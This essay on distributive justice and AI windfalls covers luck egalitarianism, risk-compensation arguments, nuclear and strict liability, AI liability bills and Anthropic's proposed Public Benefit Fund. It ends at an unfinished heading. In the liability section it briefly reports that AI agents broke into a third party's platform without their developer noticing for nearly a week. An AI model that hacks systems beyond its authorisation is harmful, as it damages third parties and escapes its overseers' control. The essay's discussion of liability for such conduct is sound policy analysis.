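The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that scientific discoveries are typically made independently by more than one person. Once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on a problem, somebody is almost bound to solve it. A famous list from 1922 has 148 examples of such multiple discoveries. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) describes similar histories for the steamboat, the telegraph and the light bulb, and reports that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who developed the invention independently.

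A list of examples can show that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews attempts to measure the rate and finds that rivals independently reach the same result in only about 2% to 3% of typical scientific papers. If the chance of somebody else making a discovery stayed at 2% to 3% a year, there would be a 54% to 67% chance that nobody else made it within 20 years. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) come closer to Merton's view, concluding from an analysis of more than 40 million articles that breakthroughs tend to come in multiples. But they counted papers as multiples if they independently displaced the same earlier work, and two papers can do that without making the same discovery.

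Rivals are more common when people can see in advance that a discovery will matter. For example, biologists who work out the shapes of proteins submitted almost 50 times as many results for the most popular group of proteins as for the median group. Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody rediscovers it within 20 years is only 12%.

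Transformative AI resembles the popular proteins, since several companies are openly pursuing it. If the leader dropped out, a rival would probably develop it soon after, but that doesn't make the leader's success pure chance. Merton thought a scientific genius was worth a considerable number of other scientists, because it would take many people to make all of the genius's discoveries. Similarly, a company that repeatedly beats its rivals is probably doing something better.

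### What luck egalitarians believe

Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck rather than their own choices. If a sunny summer doubles Ana's tomato crop while hail ruins her equally hard-working neighbour's, a luck egalitarian thinks Ana should share. The neighbour's claim comes from the unfair difference between them, so she does not have to show that she owned or produced anything.

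John Rawls prepared the way for this view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that nobody deserves their natural talents or the family they were born into, and that even the willingness to work hard depends partly on upbringing. But he thought inequalities were just if they did as much as possible for the people who are worst off. On his view, the winner of an AI race could keep an enormous prize if any smaller one would leave the poorest with less.

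In 1981, Ronald Dworkin distinguished brute luck from option luck. If lightning burns down Ana's bakery, that is bad brute luck. If she loses her savings betting on a horse, that is bad option luck, and she has no claim on people who didn't bet. Insurance connects the two, because if Ana could have insured the bakery at a fair price and chose not to, she took a gamble, and her loss is partly option luck.

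People cannot buy insurance before birth against having few marketable talents, so Dworkin asked what cover they would choose if they had equal wealth and did not know what their talents would earn. He thought few would insure against failing to earn a film star's income, because the premiums would be ruinous, but most would insure against earning very little. He argued that taxes should reproduce that cover. By this test, a farmer in Malawi would be entitled to a decent minimum, which is much more than she has, but not to an equal share of an AI windfall.

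The economist Gregory Mankiw thinks this kind of reasoning would also justify compulsory kidney donation. As PBS describes his argument, people who did not know whether their kidneys would fail would agree to give up a healthy one if somebody else needed it. Few of us would accept being forced to do that, so he asks why we should accept compulsory sharing of what people earn. One answer is that a person has a stronger claim to her own kidney than a company has to all its profits. People are born with their kidneys, but Bell's company had a monopoly only because judges chose to read the patent broadly.

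G. A. Cohen attributed more to luck than Dworkin did. Dworkin held people responsible for tastes and ambitions they were glad to have. In 1989, Cohen argued that we should also ask how they came to have them. The founder of an AI company may be willing to take large risks because her rich parents would rescue her if she failed. Dworkin could still hold her responsible for her boldness, but Cohen would ask how much of it came from her parents' money.

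### Whether the winners simply won a bet

Suppose two AI companies have equally able staff, equal budgets and the same plan. A fire at a chip factory delays one, so the other finishes six months earlier, signs up the world's customers and makes $6.4 trillion a year, while the delayed company makes nothing. Neither company did anything to deserve its luck, so the difference in their earnings is morally arbitrary, and a luck egalitarian would want to correct it.

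In real races, luck and merit are harder to separate. The winner might have found a second chip supplier in case of trouble, which would be good judgement rather than luck. Bell succeeded partly because he had an insight about electric currents, but also because his lawyer overruled him and a rival was occupied with other problems. Nobody could say what percentage of his company's profits came from each.

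Even if the fire decided the race, the losing investors knew they might lose. They could have reduced the risk by buying shares in both companies. Even if they misjudged the odds, they chose to bet. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* suggests that investors in the "New Economy" bubble may have overestimated how much of an innovation's value companies could keep. Most people would not think the rest of us owed those investors compensation for their losses. Between investors, then, the winner's gain looks like option luck.

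The farmer in Malawi is in a different position because nobody offered her the bet. Even if an AI company sells shares to the public, she needs savings and a way to buy them, and earlier investors have usually paid far less. Dworkin's defence of option luck assumes that people start with equal resources and can take the same gambles, but neither is true of people born without access to capital and computing power.

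Yet the opportunity the farmer missed was worth much less than the winner's prize. Suppose an early investor could pay $100 for a 1% chance of $15,000. That chance was worth $150 on average, so being unable to invest cost the farmer an average of $50. If other investors had bid the price up to $150, missing the chance would have cost her nothing on average.

Cohen could reply that the average doesn't matter, because the farmer is far poorer than the winning investors and never chose to be. This is a powerful complaint, but it applies equally against people who inherited oil fields or apartment buildings. It gives her a claim on the very rich in general, and AI investors would owe more than the others only if they were richer. Poorer people would also be owed more, so a banker in Zurich would probably pay instead of receiving an equal dividend.

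### Sharing with the runner-up or with everyone

A close finish is good evidence that luck separated the winner from the runner-up. But if the injustice is the difference between their outcomes, the obvious remedy is for the two companies to pool their profits, which would give each of them $3.2 trillion a year and leave the farmer with nothing.

The 1879 settlement was a pool of this kind. Western Union and the Bell company divided the proceeds, while telephone customers in 55 cities lost the benefit of competition. Pooling might be fair to the contestants and, judging by the model of a windfall clause, might make an AI race safer, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the public is owed a share.

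To justify sharing the gains with everyone, a luck egalitarian has to argue that people outside the race are worse off through no choice of their own. That may well be true, but the argument hardly depends on how close the race was. If the winner had finished ten years ahead through brilliance, a farmer who never entered the race would be just as poor and just as blameless. The fact that Bell and Gray filed on the same day therefore mainly supports Gray's claim to a share.

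### What the winner contributed

Many people think the winner deserves its profits because of what it has done for others. If Ana invents a better oven and 10,000 bakers gladly pay her $100 each, she becomes $1 million richer and they are better off too. Mankiw defends high incomes this way, based on his view that people should receive what they contribute, which he calls "just deserts".

*Defending the One Percent?* (2014), a philosophical reply to Mankiw, distinguishes his claim that large contributions cause high incomes from his claim that they justify them. The first could be true even if the second were false. *Just Deserts?* also challenges the economics, arguing that earnings depend on bargaining power as well as contribution. The telephone case supports that criticism, since Bell's contribution was the same in Britain and America but the American courts gave his company a much stronger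 position.

Mankiw's side can cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus. Using American data from after the Second World War, he calculated that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society, net of production costs. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) describes this as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. If contribution determines what people deserve, innovators look badly underpaid, and it is hard to see why they should give back part of the $2.20.

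The estimate is an average and may not apply to a windfall. If $6.4 trillion a year were 2.2% of the value an AI company created, the total would be about $291 trillion, more than twice what the world economy now produces in a year. AI might eventually be that valuable. If it isn't, a company with such profits would be keeping a much larger share of the value it created than innovators usually do.

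Crediting the winner of a close race with the whole value of its product also overstates its contribution. Suppose a product is worth $100 billion a year to society for 20 years, or $2 trillion, and the company that launches it keeps 2.2%, or $44 billion. If a rival would have launched the same product six months later, the winner has only given society the product six months sooner, which is worth $50 billion. The table shows how the winner's contribution depends on the rival, ignoring interest.

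| When a rival would have launched the product | What the winner added | The winner's $44 billion as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $2,000 billion | 2.2% |
| Five years later | $500 billion | 8.8% |
| Six months later | $50 billion | 88% |
| One day later | $0.27 billion | 16,060% |

So a reward that is a small share of a product's value can still equal most of what the winner added, or many times that amount. A winner that keeps 2.2% of the product's value takes more than it contributed if its lead is shorter than about 161 days. A company with a lasting monopoly might keep 20%. It would then collect $400 billion for bringing the product forward by six months, eight times what those months were worth.

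Oddly, however, the two companies' contributions measured this way add up to only $50 billion, even though society gained $2 trillion, because the runner-up added nothing once the winner was there. Shapley's method avoids this by averaging what each company adds in every possible order. The winner adds $2,000 billion if we count it before the runner-up and $50 billion if after, an average of $1,025 billion. The runner-up's average is $975 billion. On this measure, the winner has only a slightly stronger claim to the reward than the company it beat, and the public still has no claim. To include other people, we would have to count their contributions, such as the taxes that funded research or the writing used as training data. The farmer in Malawi may not have contributed, and she would then have no claim based on desert.

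A defender of the winner could say that the rival was only six months behind because both were racing for the prize. Lemley thinks the fear of losing a patent race may speed up invention, though he finds the historical evidence mixed. If both companies would have taken ten years longer without a prize, the race gave society an extra $1 trillion. This is a good reason to offer a prize, but the companies share the credit for that gain. The prize also only needs to be large enough to make them compete. That may not be very large, since Nordhaus suggested that innovators work so cheaply partly because they overestimate their chances.

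It is uncertain how much sooner Americans had telephones because of Bell. Western Union's rapid growth suggests that they would soon have had them without him, although by 1878 its engineers could learn from his work. The dissenting justices thought Drawbaugh had invented the telephone years before Bell, yet even Bradley, one of them, wrote that without Bell it might still not have been in public use in 1888. Drawbaugh had treated it mostly as a curiosity, so an inventor can be first and still contribute very little. A fair measure of desert would therefore have to credit the people who brought an invention into use as well as those who thought of it.

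### Whether justice is about luck at all

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who coined the term "luck egalitarianism", thinks luck egalitarians misunderstand the purpose of equality. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she objected that their view abandons people who make bad choices. An uninsured driver who causes a crash would have no claim to treatment, however badly he was hurt. She also found the view insulting to the people it helps, because a government that compensates them for lacking talent must officially tell them they are inferior.

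Anderson thinks justice concerns how people stand in relation to one another. Nobody should be able to dominate or exploit anybody else, and everyone should have what they need to live as an equal citizen, including food, education and a political voice, even if they have made bad choices. She would accept large differences in income above that level, provided the rich could not turn their money into power over others.

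This approach changes what the public can demand from the winner of an AI race. A company might earn every dollar through skill and still be able to dictate terms to its customers, its workers and perhaps governments. Paying everyone $125 a year would not reduce that power. But if the law kept the company from dominating anybody, and everyone already had enough to live as an equal, Anderson would have little objection to a fortune won by luck.

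Many of the Bell company's critics complained about high prices and poor service, which would have been just as objectionable if Bell had filed ten years before Gray. New York's Board of Trade, which did not oppose patents, protested in 1885 about how the combined telephone companies treated the public. Indiana moved to regulate telephone prices that year, and other states followed.

Anderson's view is less helpful to people far away. Imagine two islands that have never heard of each other, one rich because of good rainfall and the other poor because of drought. Neither dominates the other, so there is no unjust relationship to correct, but a luck egalitarian would still call the difference unfair. The farmer in Malawi is less isolated, because a company making $6.4 trillion a year would probably affect her country's prices, jobs and government. That gives her a reason to demand limits on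 its power, but rules could provide those limits without paying her anything.

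## Paying for imposed risk: a damaged dock and nuclear liability

If a company in California builds an AI system that could kill the farmer in Malawi, it puts her in danger without asking her. It may owe her something for that, even if the system turns out to be safe. Her complaint would not depend on luck or on the winner's power over her. A case about a damaged dock shows how someone can owe money without having done anything wrong.

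### A ship, a dock and a storm

On 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By the time the crew finished, at about ten that night, the wind had reached 50 miles per hour and no tug could tow the ship away. The crew kept it tied to the dock and replaced each rope that wore out, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, causing damage that a jury put at $500.

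The judges agreed that the crew had acted sensibly, since leaving in such weather would have been reckless. The shipowner argued that it therefore owed nothing. The Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910) rejected that argument because the crew had deliberately held the ship in place, saving it at the dock owner's expense. If they had taken a valuable cable lying on the dock, they would have owed its price, however badly they needed it. The court added that a starving man may take food but should pay for it once he can.

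The shipowner had to pay because it chose to use someone else's property, whether or not it was to blame. It would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock. Two judges dissented because they thought a dock owner who does business with ships accepts the risk of storms, and they saw no reason why replacing a rope should make the shipowner liable.

The farmer's claim is better than the dock owner's in one respect: she has no contract with the AI company, so it can't say that she accepted the risk. But she may never suffer any damage, whereas the dock owner had already suffered $500 of it. The cases also differ because the ship was caught in a storm, while AI companies choose to build dangerous systems. A company might reply that its rivals would build them anyway, but that pressure comes from the companies themselves.

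The dock owner received compensation for the damage but no share of the value of the ship that the dock had saved. This kind of debt depends on what the victim lost, so it doesn't grow when the other party profits.

### From damage to danger

If the storm had died down before the ship hit the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing, even though the crew had put the dock at the same risk. A claim against an AI company that harms nobody therefore needs a further argument that risk alone can create a debt.

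Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that risk is no longer itself a violation. If every risk counted as a violation, nobody could drive, because any driver might kill a pedestrian. But if only actual harm counted, a man could play Russian roulette on strangers and owe them nothing whenever the chamber was empty.

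Nozick's principle of compensation requires people to pay when they forbid someone else's risky activity, not when they impose risks themselves. An epileptic driver might never crash, so if others ban him from driving for their own safety, they must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping with taxi fares. Nozick limited the principle to ordinary activities that people can't give up without serious disadvantage. He excluded Russian roulette and unusual manufacturing processes, and training an advanced AI model looks more like an unusual manufacturing process than like driving to work. On his view, a government that stopped a company from building dangerous AI would probably owe it nothing.

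That partly helps the public's case, because people with the right to stop a project can ask for money in return for letting it continue. But if they don't stop it, Nozick's principle doesn't determine what the company owes them.

In their 2012 survey *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff explain why simple rules fail here. Requiring everyone's consent would forbid almost everything people do, while adding up harms and benefits would let a company seriously endanger a few people for the slight convenience of millions. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested a middle course, in which exposing someone to risk is acceptable if she belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but most of them gain from having roads. The farmer doesn't endanger anyone in California, so the system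 would have to benefit her in some other way, perhaps through a share of the profits.

John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk can wrong someone even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options. If Ana's neighbour hides a trap in her garden, she has fewer safe paths than she thinks, even if she never steps on it. An AI system that might kill everyone is like a trap on every path, because the farmer could do nothing to avoid it. Oberdiek's account explains what she could complain about, but not how much compensation she should get.

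### Bostrom's argument from shared danger

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They imagine a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. Their argument has four steps.

1. Building superintelligent AI creates some risk of destroying humanity.
2. Everybody bears that risk, including the girl, who has no part in the project and hasn't agreed to it.
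3. Fairness requires that people who bear such a risk receive a commensurate part of the benefits if the project succeeds.
4. A successful project should therefore share its benefits with everyone it endangered, which includes at least everyone alive during the dangerous transition.

They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider having people compensated for the risk of harm they bear, especially when full compensation afterwards would be impossible because the victims would be dead or the payer would lack the money. The argument is meant for anyone who gives fairness some weight, and it doesn't specify how much people should be paid.

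The argument from imposed risk identifies the claimants more clearly than the other grounds for sharing do. The farmer doesn't have to show that she helped build AI, owned what went into it or would have entered the race. The argument also applies to companies that lose the race, because they may have endangered her just as much as the winner did.

The third step is the questionable one, because "commensurate" could refer to the risk or to the benefits. If it refers to the risk, the company owes the same amount whether it earns $6 billion or $6 trillion. If it refers to the benefits, the girl is treated like an investor, who takes a risk and gets a share of whatever the project earns. She risks more than any investor, but investors bargain for their shares in advance, and nobody bargained with her. The nearest substitute for that bargain is the price she would have asked for accepting the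 risk.

### What a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would cost

Economists estimate such prices from what people pay to avoid small risks, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 1,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $100,000 to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Some estimates for the poorest countries put it at about $100,000, while the US Department of Transportation uses roughly $13 million.

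Suppose AI development exposes each of the world's 8.3 billion people to a one-time 1 in 1,000 chance of death. That is 8.3 million expected deaths.

| Value of a statistical life | Owed to each person | Total | Share of a year's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100 | $830 billion | 0.65% |
| $13 million | $13,000 | $107.9 trillion | 84% |

The company in the earlier examples, with profits of $6.4 trillion a year, could pay the lower total with about seven weeks' profit. The higher total would take all its profits for almost 17 years.

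The gap comes from people's incomes, since the danger is the same in both rows. Poor people pay less to avoid risk because they have less money. If each person received their own price, the farmer might get $100 and a banker in Zurich $13,000 for the same chance of dying, which is hard to defend as just. A single price for everyone avoids that, but someone would have to choose it, and the choice could change the bill by a factor of 130.

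Leaders of AI companies have given estimates of the risk much higher than 1 in 1,000. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that there was a 20% chance of annihilation. These are guesses, and going badly doesn't necessarily mean that everyone dies. But an executive who gives such a figure in public can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable.

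At a 20% chance of death, even the lower value of a statistical life would put the bill at $166 trillion, more than the world's annual output. The method no longer works at risks this high, because people who would accept $100 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of death wouldn't necessarily accept $20,000 for a 1 in 5 chance, and many would refuse any sum. If the leaders' estimates are anywhere near right, a payment wouldn't resolve the farmer's complaint, which is that the company is building the system at all.

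### If nobody is left to pay

If AI killed everyone, the harm would go uncompensated because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The company would therefore make payments only to people who had escaped that harm.

The payment might still make sense as danger money. A diver who gets a bonus for a hazardous job keeps it when she comes back safely, because she was paid for taking the risk. But she agreed to the job, and she can usually insist on being paid whether or not the job succeeds. To treat the farmer the same way, a company would have to pay her while the danger lasted. Even the lower total of $830 billion is about 12 years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company that had to pay in advance might be unable to go ahead, which some people would consider the right result.

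Some people might welcome the gamble. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligent AI could greatly extend human lives, so anyone who hopes to live long enough to benefit may want it soon. For an old man with a year to live, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death may be worth accepting for a chance of a cure. A company still isn't entitled to decide for him, just as Ana can't bet her neighbour's savings without permission, even at excellent odds. But the possible benefit suggests that a company would owe less to people who can expect to gain, provided that the cures reach them.

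### Payment, consent and permission

Unlike the crew of the *Reynolds*, who had no time to negotiate with the dock owner, AI companies have had years. But they could hardly negotiate with 8.3 billion people, any one of whom might refuse. Realistically, governments would have to decide for them which risks companies may take. That works better for Americans than for the farmer, whose government has little influence over a company in California.

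Paying can also make people feel entitled to do what they pay for. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, some of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting seem to have come to see the fine as the price of extra time.

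The fine was small, and a larger one would presumably have worked. The size of the payment may matter for companies too. A payment of $1 per person could become a cheap way to silence objections, while one of $13,000 would stop almost any project. But even a well-chosen price leaves the decision to the company, and no price is right for a risk that nobody should take. A government would also need safety rules and the power to stop a company that is willing to pay.

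### Paying only after success

A windfall clause pays nothing unless a company makes enormous profits. If the chance of a windfall is 10%, a payment that depends on it has to be ten times as large as a guaranteed one to have the same expected value. The farmer's $100 would become $1,000, and the total would rise from $830 billion to $8.3 trillion, which is more than the example company's annual profit.

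Many of the people who bore the risk would die before they could be paid. About 60 million people die each year, so if a windfall came in ten years, roughly 600 million of those now alive would be dead. Their heirs could inherit the claim, but only if somebody had kept a record of it. A business that an AI agent hacks this year also needs compensation sooner, because it may be bankrupt in ten years.

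### What a safe company would owe

Suppose two companies each make $6.4 trillion a year. The careless one exposed everybody to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and the more careful one to a 1 in 100,000 chance. At the lower value of a statistical life, the careless company owes $830 billion and the careful one $8.3 billion. Under a windfall clause, each would pay $1,036 billion a year.

The argument from shared danger supports charging companies for the danger they create, so it supports sharing a windfall only when the company that created the danger also makes the profits. A company that endangered nobody would owe nothing under this argument, however rich it became, while one that took terrible risks and then went bankrupt would owe a great deal and have no money to pay it.

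Profit and risk may go together fairly often. Bova and colleagues assume in their model of an AI race that companies can go faster by cutting safety. The most capable systems could also be both the most profitable and the most dangerous. A share of profits would then be like a fuel tax, which charges drivers roughly for the wear they cause to roads. But drivers pay less fuel tax when they drive less, while a company that takes more care would owe just as much unless the extra care reduced its profits.

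Bostrom and colleagues warn that making innovators pay for the harm they risk, without rewarding them for the benefits they bring to others, could produce worse incentives than doing neither. William Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create. At that rate, an innovator whose project would bring society $100 of benefits and $10 of expected harm would collect $2.20 and owe $10. The innovator would abandon the project, and society would lose $90 in net benefits. This concern is weaker for a company that keeps much more than 2.2%, as a company with a windfall may.

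### How nuclear operators pay for accidents

The United States has dealt with a similar problem since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Power companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't cover the whole risk. The act promises compensation to the public and limits what the industry has to pay.

The money comes in two layers. The operator of each nuclear site must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments, whoever caused it. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16.3 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal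 defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

An AI pool like this would make the companies that lose the AI race contribute as well as the winner. It would also give companies a reason to monitor one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, partly because one operator's mistake could be expensive for them all. But the pool would also let a careless company pass most of the cost of an accident to its rivals, so it works only alongside inspections and strict licences.

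The limit is harder to justify. At $13 million for each death, $16.3 billion would cover about 1,250 deaths and leave nothing for evacuated homes or ruined farms. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. In a disaster of that size, Americans would bear most of the cost unless Congress stepped in. They receive nothing for accepting that risk, because the act pays only for harm. The Risk Compensation Principle would apply to the risk of harm above the limit.

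Removing the limit on liability doesn't ensure that the operator can pay, though. Japanese law made Fukushima's operator liable without limit but required it to have only 120 billion yen of cover. The operator couldn't pay the rest, and the government had to set up a fund to keep it in business.

### Liability as a rival to profit sharing

AI companies have already caused damage that somebody has to pay for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. He thinks the law already has a suitable rule, strict liability, under which people who carry out ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, must pay for the harm they cause even if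 they took every reasonable precaution. The reasoning resembles that of the dock case, because an activity can be worth doing and still oblige whoever does it to pay for the damage.

Several members of Congress now want to write something similar into law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan drafted, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

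The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, goes further. Its sponsors published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, put government evaluators inside AI companies, and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The outline adds civil penalties for violations and lets states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Civil penalties punish a company for endangering people, but the money usually goes to the government rather than to those people.

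Liability has clear advantages over sharing profits. It compensates the people who were harmed, and a company can reduce what it owes by being careful. It also applies to companies that make no profit, as long as they have money to pay. Kahn (2026) lists some drawbacks in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Liability could discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter, and push AI companies to compete with their own customers. It also might not make the companies any safer.

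One reason it might not is that a company can lose only what it has. At $13 million per death, Anthropic's entire November valuation of $1.5 trillion would cover about 115,000 deaths. A disaster that killed 100 million people would cost the company no more than one that killed 115,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

In a 2024 article, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should add punitive damages to smaller cases when the company's conduct also risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. Suppose a company's systems cause ten break-ins that it can afford to pay for, and over the same period create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Its expected cost is $10 billion, so a court could add $1 billion to the damages in each of the ten cases. The company would then pay for the danger while it still had money and the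 victims were still alive. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) still thinks Congress or the courts need to change the rules before AI companies will answer for catastrophic risks.

Weil's proposal gives companies the right incentive, but it doesn't satisfy Bostrom's argument. Punitive damages normally go to whoever brought the case, so Hugging Face might collect $1 billion for a danger that everybody shared. If courts sent the punitive damages to a fund for everyone at risk, each person would get about 12 cents from each case, or $1.20 from all ten. That sum is small, but unlike the payment under any windfall formula, it is based on an estimate of the danger.

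The farmer might also struggle to use an American liability law. In 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned most of the firm that ran the plant, so victims sued Union Carbide in the United States. An American judge sent the case to India, where the company settled in 1989 for $470 million.

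## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund: gift or payment of what is owed?

In October 2026, Anthropic proposed setting aside shares now worth about $75 billion, though no court had required it to. Union Carbide paid far less for the Bhopal disaster, and did so because the Indian government had sued it on the victims' behalf. Anthropic's proposal would be an extraordinarily large gift if the public has no claim on the company's wealth. But if the public does have a claim, Anthropic may be taking credit for paying part of a debt, and it may be paying the wrong people.

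### What Anthropic announced

*Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 18 October 2026) sets out the fund's terms. If stockholders approve, Anthropic will commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and Anthropic's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

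The fund would be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns entirely, not a charity. American private foundations have to give away about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $3.75 billion on $75 billion, but an LLC doesn't have to give away anything. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), the law professor Steven Dean points out that Anthropic could even take all the money back.

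Until the fund sells its shares or gives them away, Anthropic in effect holds a stake in itself. Suppose Ana writes the food bank a cheque for $200 and keeps it in her desk. She may fully intend to hand it over, but until she does, the $200 is still hers.

Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it could switch between forms of giving, which is a reasonable motive. American charities generally can't give cash to people who don't need it, so a charity would struggle to pay a banker in Zurich as well as a farmer in Malawi. An LLC could pay both, which matters to anyone who thinks everybody has an equal claim to the money.

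Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting earlier pledges. KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* notes that this excludes anything the board adds later. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of November's share sale. That is about 7.5% of the company. The new fund accounts for another 5%, so the remaining 7.5% or so would have to come mainly from employees' donations and Anthropic's matching shares. About half the employees take part in the matching programme (Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026)).

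After giving away $112 billion, the founders would have $28 billion left, or an average of $4 billion each. But a pledge can take a long time to become a donation. Pollard quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Within a day of Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk promised to give every child in America one of his shares in SpaceX, his rocket company, next year (Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*). The gift would be worth about $10.8 billion, or roughly 1% of Musk's stake (Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*). Each child would get about $150. Ray Madoff, another law professor, told Marketplace that Musk could save about $7 billion in tax by giving the shares through a charity. American taxpayers would then bear most of the cost of the gift.

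### What is still undecided

Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund, who would receive its money, when payments would begin or what the baseline was, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic promised more details in the coming months, along with a report on its public benefit. It does not appear to have announced the result of a stockholder vote since then. On 22 November, after the shares had started trading, Pollard still described the 5% as a plan.

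If the vote takes place now that Anthropic is listed, the founders can probably decide it alone. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. That share carries no claim on profits, so the founders can donate 80% of their equity without losing those votes (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

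The board, which decides whether to add each further 2%, has seven directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects three directors. Other stockholders elect another three, and the founders hold most of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control must approve the nominee (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The trust is therefore a partial check on the founders, but the public does not elect its trustees, and they can't run the company from day to day.

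### How large the fund could become

The phrase "every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline" has two possible meanings, which give very different results if the company's value rises tenfold.

If the steps compound, each threshold is 50% higher than the one before, so the thresholds are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1, 7.6 and 11.4 times the baseline. A tenfold rise reaches five of them, so the fund could hold up to 5% + (5 × 2%) = 15% of the company. If each step is instead half of the original baseline, the thresholds are 1.5, 2, 2.5 and so on. A tenfold rise then reaches 18, and the fund could hold up to 5% + (18 × 2%) = 41%.

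| Value compared with the baseline | Fund's maximum share if steps compound | Fund's maximum share if steps are measured from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |
| 25 times | 19% | 101% |

Anthropic probably means that the steps compound, because otherwise the fund would eventually be owed more than the whole company. But it could also mean the more generous rule, with a ceiling it has not announced.

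The timing also depends on the baseline. If it is $1 trillion, Anthropic's November valuation of $1.5 trillion has already reached the first threshold. If it is $1.5 trillion, the board doesn't have to add anything until the company is worth $2.25 trillion.

Suppose investors value the company from the earlier examples, which makes $6.4 trillion a year in profits, at ten times its profits. It would be worth $64 trillion, or about 43 times a baseline of $1.5 trillion. With compounding steps, the fund could hold 23%. If the company paid out all its profits, the fund would receive $1,472 billion a year, or $177 for each person alive, compared with $1,036 billion under the windfall clause. But the board may skip any step. If it skipped them all, the fund would still hold 5% and would receive $320 billion a year, or $39 per person. That is over $1.1 trillion a year less, and nobody outside the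 company could appeal the board's decisions.

### Carnegie's defence of the rich giver

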